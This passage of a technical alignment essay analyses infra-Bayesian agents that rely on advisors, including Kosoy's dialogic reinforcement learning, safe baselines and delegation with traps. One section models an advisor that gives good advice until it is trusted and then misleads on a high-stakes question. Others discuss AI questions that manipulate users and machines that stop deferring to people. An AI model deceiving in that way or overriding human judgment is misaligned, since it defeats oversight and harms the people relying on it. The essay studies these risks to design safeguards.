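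The comparison therefore doesn't show that Bayesians do badly with advisors. Adding one parameter to the Bayesian's model fixes the problem, and the infra-Bayesian agent also had to be told where A ends and B begins. But the Bayesian has to predict the answers on B, and its beliefs about A are safe only if its model of B is adequate and separate from its model of A. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis makes no prediction about B, so nothing the advisor does there can count against it. This difference matters more when B is everything we haven't checked, which may contain any number of topics whose boundaries nobody knows.

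### What caution costs

If the advice on B goes on being right 80% of the time, declining forgoes 0.68 a question. Designers who suspect that the advisor is reliable on B as well can express this as a prior. Suppose they give weight $w$ to the hypothesis that the advice on B is right with probability at least 0.9, and the rest to the hypothesis that anything may happen. Following is then worth

$$0.89\,w - (1-w) = 1.89\,w - 1,$$

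which is positive if $w$ exceeds about 0.53.

The agent's decision can depend heavily on how its designers combine the two hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues give their agent a weighted mixture, as here, and a "Knightian mixture", which is the unweighted union of the sets. In the advisor game, the set "at least 0.9" lies within the set "anything", so their union is just "anything". An agent with the Knightian mixture therefore declines on B, however plausible the first hypothesis seemed.

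The threshold of 0.53 is for a single question. Over many questions, the agent can plan to test the advisor and stop if things go badly. Suppose it will face 1,000 questions on B and plans to follow until its running total on them falls to −5 or below. If anything may happen, it loses less than 6. If the advice is right with probability at least 0.9, the total has less than one chance in 50,000 of ever falling that far, and the agent earns an average of nearly 890. The plan is worth adopting if

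$$890\,w > 6\,(1-w),$$

so a weight of 0.7% is enough. Caution is cheap when mistakes cost little and the agent has time to learn from them.

### Where the constraints come from

The guarantee on A is only as reliable as the designers' reason for believing the 0.9 figure. Random checks could provide a reason. Suppose somebody draws 1,000 questions at random from a fixed pool, checks the advisor's answers and finds 960 right. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, a result this good would have a probability of less than one in a thousand if the advisor's accuracy on the pool were below 0.9. This reasoning needs no prior over advisors, but somebody has to be able to check the answers. That is feasible for factoring, since multiplying the factors together is easy, but not for every hard question.

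Kosoy has proposed something similar for learning what a person believes. If an AI samples questions from a fixed distribution and finds that it can predict the person's answers, it has gained valid information without any prior over the person's beliefs. It could then take only the actions that this information shows to be safe, and otherwise follow a baseline policy such as doing nothing.

However, she doubts her own premise that a person's answers come from a fixed or slowly changing mapping. Asking two ordinary questions in a different order may change both answers. Even an AI that is certain how somebody will answer can't be certain that they would stick to that answer after hearing a rebuttal.

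A true constraint can also be too weak to be useful. Suppose the designers know only that the advisor is right on at least 70% of all questions, again with half on each topic. Its accuracy on A might then be as low as 0.4, so following it only on A has a lower expectation of −0.16 per question. The same holds for B. But following it on both topics guarantees an average of 0.47, because the advisor can be that bad on one topic only if it is perfect on the other. To benefit, the agent has to choose a policy for both topics together and, when a question on A arrives, keep the constant that records what it would have earned on B. An agent that updated each distribution separately would decline every question.

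Unequal stakes cause a similar problem. Suppose one question in ten has stakes a hundred times as large as the rest, and the advisor is right at least 90% of the time overall. All its mistakes might be on the large questions, so following everywhere has a lower expectation of 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.01. Following only on the small questions is still worthwhile, since at least eight in nine of those answers must be right, but the agent then gets no help with the large ones.

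### An advisor that behaves well until it is trusted

An advisor might give good advice for as long as little is at stake, so as to be believed later. Suppose the agent faces 1,000 ordinary questions and then one with stakes a thousand times as large, so that it wins 1,100 or loses 1,000. Under the first hypothesis, the advice is right with probability at least 0.9 on every question. Under the second, this holds for the ordinary questions, but on the last one anything may happen. If the first has weight $w$, planning to follow on the last question adds

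$$890\,w - 1000\,(1-w)$$

to the value of the policy, so the agent should plan to follow only if $w$ is above 0.53. The advisor's record on the ordinary questions doesn't enter the calculation, because both hypotheses allow exactly the same records.

This is the problem of malign hypotheses again, except that here the advisor itself may become malign. Credal sets make it easy to state this suspicion without guessing when or how that would happen, but they don't solve the problem, because the designers still have to decide how much weight to give the suspicion.

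A more practical remedy is to keep the advisor from knowing which answers matter. If the important questions come from the same pool as the checks and look the same to the advisor, the results of random checks apply to them too. But it is hard to be confident that an advisor with much more computing power than the agent can't tell the two apart.

### Asking a person what they know

In Kosoy's proposal for "dialogic reinforcement learning", the advisor is the AI's user, and the AI asks questions to learn what the user knows. Over a long enough future, the AI should come close to the best policy according to the user's own values and beliefs. Kosoy calls this requirement a subjective regret bound.

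The AI asks questions in a formal language that can refer to its observations, actions and rewards, and to ways the user might be manipulated. It might ask for the probability of a statement or the expected value of a quantity. The questions can be too complicated for a person to read, so the AI attaches an explanation in ordinary language. The user first judges whether the explanation fairly represents the question, then answers if they can.

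The questions themselves might manipulate the user. To prevent this, Kosoy proposes quantilization, choosing at random among the better options instead of always taking the one that scores best. She assumes that finding a useful question takes much less optimization than finding a harmful one. If so, moderate selection would produce useful questions while keeping harmful ones rare.

Kosoy wants to assume little about the user's competence. When the user can't answer, Kosoy compares the AI only with an agent that knows every answer the user could have given. When the user's answers contradict one another, the AI points out the contradiction and asks the user to resolve it. When the user changes an answer, the AI believes the later one. It asks for a committed answer just before doing anything irreversible.

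The proposal also allows for logical uncertainty. If the AI followed only what the user knows, the user's limited computing power might limit the AI as well. Kosoy therefore lets the user's beliefs refer to programs that the user can't run. An engineer might believe that a bridge is safe if it passes a certain simulation, but have no computer that could finish the simulation. An AI with a faster computer could run it and act on the result. This is Turing reinforcement learning, with the user supplying the beliefs and the AI running the programs.

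Dialogic reinforcement learning is a sketch without a proved theorem. Kosoy has posed a simplified version as a research problem, in which each query returns a number, returns nothing or ends the game with zero reward. The task is to find assumptions under which an agent that asks few questions can do nearly as well as one that knows the user's beliefs. Credal sets have only a small role in the sketch. Kosoy lists Knightian uncertainty about rewards as one of several kinds of value the formal language might describe.

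### Users who change their minds

People often change their minds in ways that don't look like Bayesian updating. When a user does this, there is no single prior against which to measure the AI's regret. Kosoy suggests treating each possible history as a separate player in a game. Each player has the beliefs and values that the user would have after that history, and regret measures how far the AI departs from an equilibrium among the players.

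This treats learning about one's values differently from having them changed. A user who tries a food and finds that they dislike it has learned something about their own values, and the AI has a reason to help with that. If somebody manipulates the user into liking the food, the user's values have changed, and earlier players have a reason to prevent this.

Kosoy points out that the resulting guarantee still assumes realizability, so it does not apply if the user's beliefs are too complex for the AI to model accurately. The AI might capture some features of those beliefs with incomplete models, her earlier name for hypotheses that are sets. She warns that this may not be good enough, in which case an AI could be powerful enough to do catastrophic damage without knowing enough to avoid it.

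She therefore adds a second requirement, which should hold even when the AI can't model the user. She takes some event $S$, such as the arrival of a better AI, and compares two plans. Until $S$, the first plan follows a safe baseline and the second follows the learning AI. Both then switch to the policy that is best according to the user's values. The AI's dangerousness with respect to $S$ is the expected utility of the first plan minus that of the second.

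Suppose the baseline earns nothing before $S$ and leaves resources worth 100. The learning AI earns 5 before $S$ but uses up resources worth 40. Its dangerousness is 100 − (5 + 60) = 35, although it looked better than the baseline before $S$. Low dangerousness for every $S$ would mean running the AI never makes things much worse than not running it. Kosoy thinks such a bound may be achievable, partly because random sampling gives information that needs no prior, but she hasn't proved it.

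A related idea covers the case where the AI's assumptions are wrong from the start. The AI's prior assigns a small probability to a hypothesis under which all its other assumptions are false and it should shut down at once. The AI shuts down as soon as it assigns a high enough probability to the user confirming this hypothesis if asked. This works only if the user notices the problem in time, so Kosoy regards it as extra protection for a system that is already close to safe.

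### What the user believes about the AI's choices

A user who advises an AI needs opinions about what would happen if the AI acted differently. Such opinions raise the same puzzles as Newcomb's problem, since other people may respond to what they expect the AI to do. For example, a user might believe that criminals will threaten the AI only if its policy is to give in.

Here Kosoy does use an infra-Bayesian construction. From the user's point of view, choosing the AI's policy is an action, and the user has beliefs about what each policy would lead to. To turn these beliefs into a hypothesis for the AI, Murphy takes Omega's part from Kosoy's model of Newcomb's problem and guesses the AI's policy. The environment then behaves as the user believes it would under the guessed policy, and a wrong guess that the AI exposes is again never the worst case. In the example, the AI judges "never give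 in" by the result the user expects, which is that the criminals don't bother.

The construction also works if the user's beliefs are a set of probabilities. Murphy then chooses from the set as well as guessing the policy. This is the part of the dialogic proposal closest to an infra-Bayesian treatment of an advisor, but it only translates the user's beliefs into a hypothesis. The AI still has to find out what those beliefs are, and any error in them becomes an error in its hypothesis.

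### Preferences that no hypothesis describes

Demski applies the argument about realizability to human preferences. He argues that we have no particular reason to think a person's preferences belong to any class of hypotheses that somebody could write down. He says infra-Bayesianism removes part of this problem, because the designers need only assume that the preferences satisfy some constraints they can describe.

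He thinks this leaves out how people's preferences change as they think about them. Some changes are irrational, but others come from legitimate reflection. He therefore wants even simple models of alignment to treat the human as a radical probabilist, whose opinions can change without new evidence. He sees a person's values as the endpoint of a long deliberation, and a program might approach that endpoint in the limit without being able to compute it.

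Kosoy finds it fairly easy to picture herself with a fixed utility function, except for the way she discounts the future. She gives more weight to arguments about rational agents in general than to arguments about the nature of human values, and says that a theory with all the advantages of infra-Bayesianism and a wider class of preferences would convince her. Demski admits that logical induction isn't such a theory, but suspects that a broader theory contains both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism. He suggests a market with separate buying and selling prices. The gap between them would correspond to the interval in a credal set, and the prices could change through reasoning alone.

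In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give a mathematical account of a machine that learns a person's preferences and decides when to consult that person. The person first reveals some preferences by making choices. The machine then considers replacing the status quo with a new option. It can carry out the new option, do nothing or defer to the person.

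A small example shows why uncertainty favours deferring. Suppose a machine can keep the status quo, which is worth 0 to a person, or take a new option, which is worth either 10 or −10 with equal probability. Taking the option at once and doing nothing are both worth 0 on average. If the machine defers to a person who always chooses correctly, the person accepts the option only when it is good, so deferring is worth 5. If the person chooses wrongly 20% of the time, deferring is worth 3, which is still better than either alternative. But if the machine assigns probability 1 to the option being worth 10, it calculates the value of deferring to that person as only 0.8 × 10 = 8, so it acts without deferring.

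Benavoli and colleagues prove the general version. Deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, but a machine defers to a person who makes mistakes only if it is uncertain about their preferences. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices to learn from, a machine that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, while machines that kept even a rough measure of their uncertainty often did.

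They then consider a person who judges options by two standards that can conflict. Suppose one draft reply scores 8 for honesty and 4 for kindness, and another scores 5 and 7. The person may find the two incomparable. If an experimenter forces a choice, they might pick the first when honesty happens to matter slightly more to them than kindness, and the second otherwise. Their choices then vary between occasions, and a machine that assumes a single standard will treat the variation as error. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will stop deferring to the person, even though they made no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues therefore object to training language models on forced comparisons between answers. They show that when people can say two options are incomparable, deferring to a rational person is never dominated by acting alone or doing nothing.

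This puts the imprecision in the person's preferences, whereas infra-Bayesianism puts it in the machine's own beliefs. Some critics want AI systems to learn with sets of probabilities. Benavoli and colleagues reply that precise Bayesian learning can discover imprecise preferences. A machine can have an ordinary probability distribution over which pair of standards a person uses, or even learn a lower expectation from data. That is a good answer about how to represent people, but it doesn't address realizability, because their theorems assume that the machine's prior over people is correct and known to both sides.

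Worst-case choice also causes a problem in this game. Suppose the machine knows only that the new option is worth between −10 and 10. Deferring to a perfectly rational person has a lower expectation of 0, because in the worst case the option is never good. Doing nothing is also worth 0, so a maximin machine has no reason to ask, and even a slight penalty for asking would stop it. If the person errs 20% of the time, the lower expectation of deferring falls to −2. The machine would have to give some weight to a hypothesis under which the option is sometimes good before it would prefer to ask, much as the agent needed such a hypothesis before it would test the advice on B.

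### When a person is easier to model than the world

We may not need to treat a human advisor as non-realizable. Kosoy points out in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* that, with enough computing power, a human mind might become realizable for a learning algorithm while the world as a whole is still far from realizable. An algorithm that works only in realizable settings could then learn to imitate a person and use that person's reasoning to cope with a world it couldn't model directly.

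For such an advisor, the Bayesian guarantees for imitation might apply after all, and a credal set would be needlessly vague. This reasoning does not extend to an advisor with more computing power than the agent.

Kosoy has reservations even about imitating people. Emulating a brain exactly would take a huge amount of computation, although a good enough imitation might take less. A person's writing also depends on the world they are responding to, which is still too complex for the learner. The learner needs enough data to average out these influences, and it probably needs more to imitate a longer train of thought. An imitation might therefore be good at short tasks well before it could carry out a long research project.

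### A theorem nobody seems to have proved

Kosoy's delegation theorem covers traps but requires each hypothesis to give the advisor's exact probabilities. The infra-Bayesian regret bounds allow credal sets but don't include an advisor or traps. Nobody appears to have published a theorem that covers credal sets, an advisor and traps together.

A small illustration suggests that the combination makes sense. The agent that puts Kosoy's two environments, with *a* and *b* swapped, into one credal set waits forever and gets 0.6 a round instead of trying for 1. Suppose it can now delegate to an advisor who never takes the action that leads to the trap. Each time the agent delegates, the advisor takes the good action with probability at least 0.01, whatever has happened before, and otherwise waits. The agent knows nothing else about when the advisor waits, and the pattern may be too complex for it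 to compute.

The agent can delegate until the advisor takes *a* or *b*, then copy that action. Under every distribution in the set, this takes at most 100 delegations on average, and the agent loses 0.4 in each round that the advisor waits. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent is guaranteed at least 9,960 on average, compared with 6,000 for always waiting.

A general theorem would have to replace Kosoy's test for when to delegate. Her agent takes an action without delegating only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. With credal sets, "might" could mean that at least one distribution in the set gives the action a positive probability. A hypothesis that leaves the advisor's behaviour open would then allow every action, including traps. If "might" instead means that every distribution in the set gives the action a positive probability, the same hypothesis would make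 the agent delegate forever. The hypotheses therefore have to connect the advisor with the environment, for instance by ruling out that the advisor ever enters a trap, and leave only its harmless habits open.

The same choice arises in work on imitation. The minimum rule of Cohen and colleagues is already a lower expectation over a set of complete models. If one of the models were a credal set that left open which of two identical forms to choose, the lowest probability of each form would be zero, and the imitator would ask about the forms every time. To stop asking, an agent must know that it doesn't matter which form is chosen, and it can't learn this from imitation alone.

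*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) inspired that rule and perhaps comes closest to the missing theorem. Its agent ranks its models of the world by current weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95%. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03, it would keep the first three. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them, and sometimes defers to a mentor. It therefore combines worst-case choice with an advisor, but each model is a complete description of the world, and the rule has no counterpart to the constant that keeps an infra-Bayesian agent to its plan.

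*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the imitator's caution to an agent that also pursues a goal. The agent must stay statistically close to the cautious imitator, so it may decline to choose any action. Ideally, it then asks a person for help. The models of the person are again complete distributions.

The theorem would also need a limit on how often the agent delegates. Kosoy's proof derives one from how much the agent learns each time it delegates, but if the hypotheses leave much of the advisor's behaviour unspecified, the agent may not rule out any of them by watching the advisor. In the small case, the limit comes from the assumption that the advisor takes the good action at least 1% of the time.

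Finally, regret against the lower expectation misses some permanent damage, so the theorem would need a second measure. Kosoy's "Hippocratic principle" could supply one. It requires that an AI not make things worse, by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. Let $V_{\text{user}}$ and $V_{\text{AI}}$ be the expected values of the outcome with the user and the AI in charge. The requirement is that

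$$E\bigl[\max(V_{\text{user}} - V_{\text{AI}},\, 0)\bigr] \le \epsilon,$$

where the average is over the AI's prior and the bound has to hold whenever one chooses to measure the outcome. If the AI does better by 10 in one of two equally likely worlds and worse by 4 in the other, the left-hand side is 2, because the gain in one world doesn't offset the loss in the other.

An AI that always delegates meets this requirement trivially, so the requirement is useful only alongside a regret bound and a limit on delegation. The requirement also averages over a prior, whereas an infra-Bayesian version would have to bound the loss under every distribution in the true credal set, including those in which the advisor's behaviour depends on what the AI has done.
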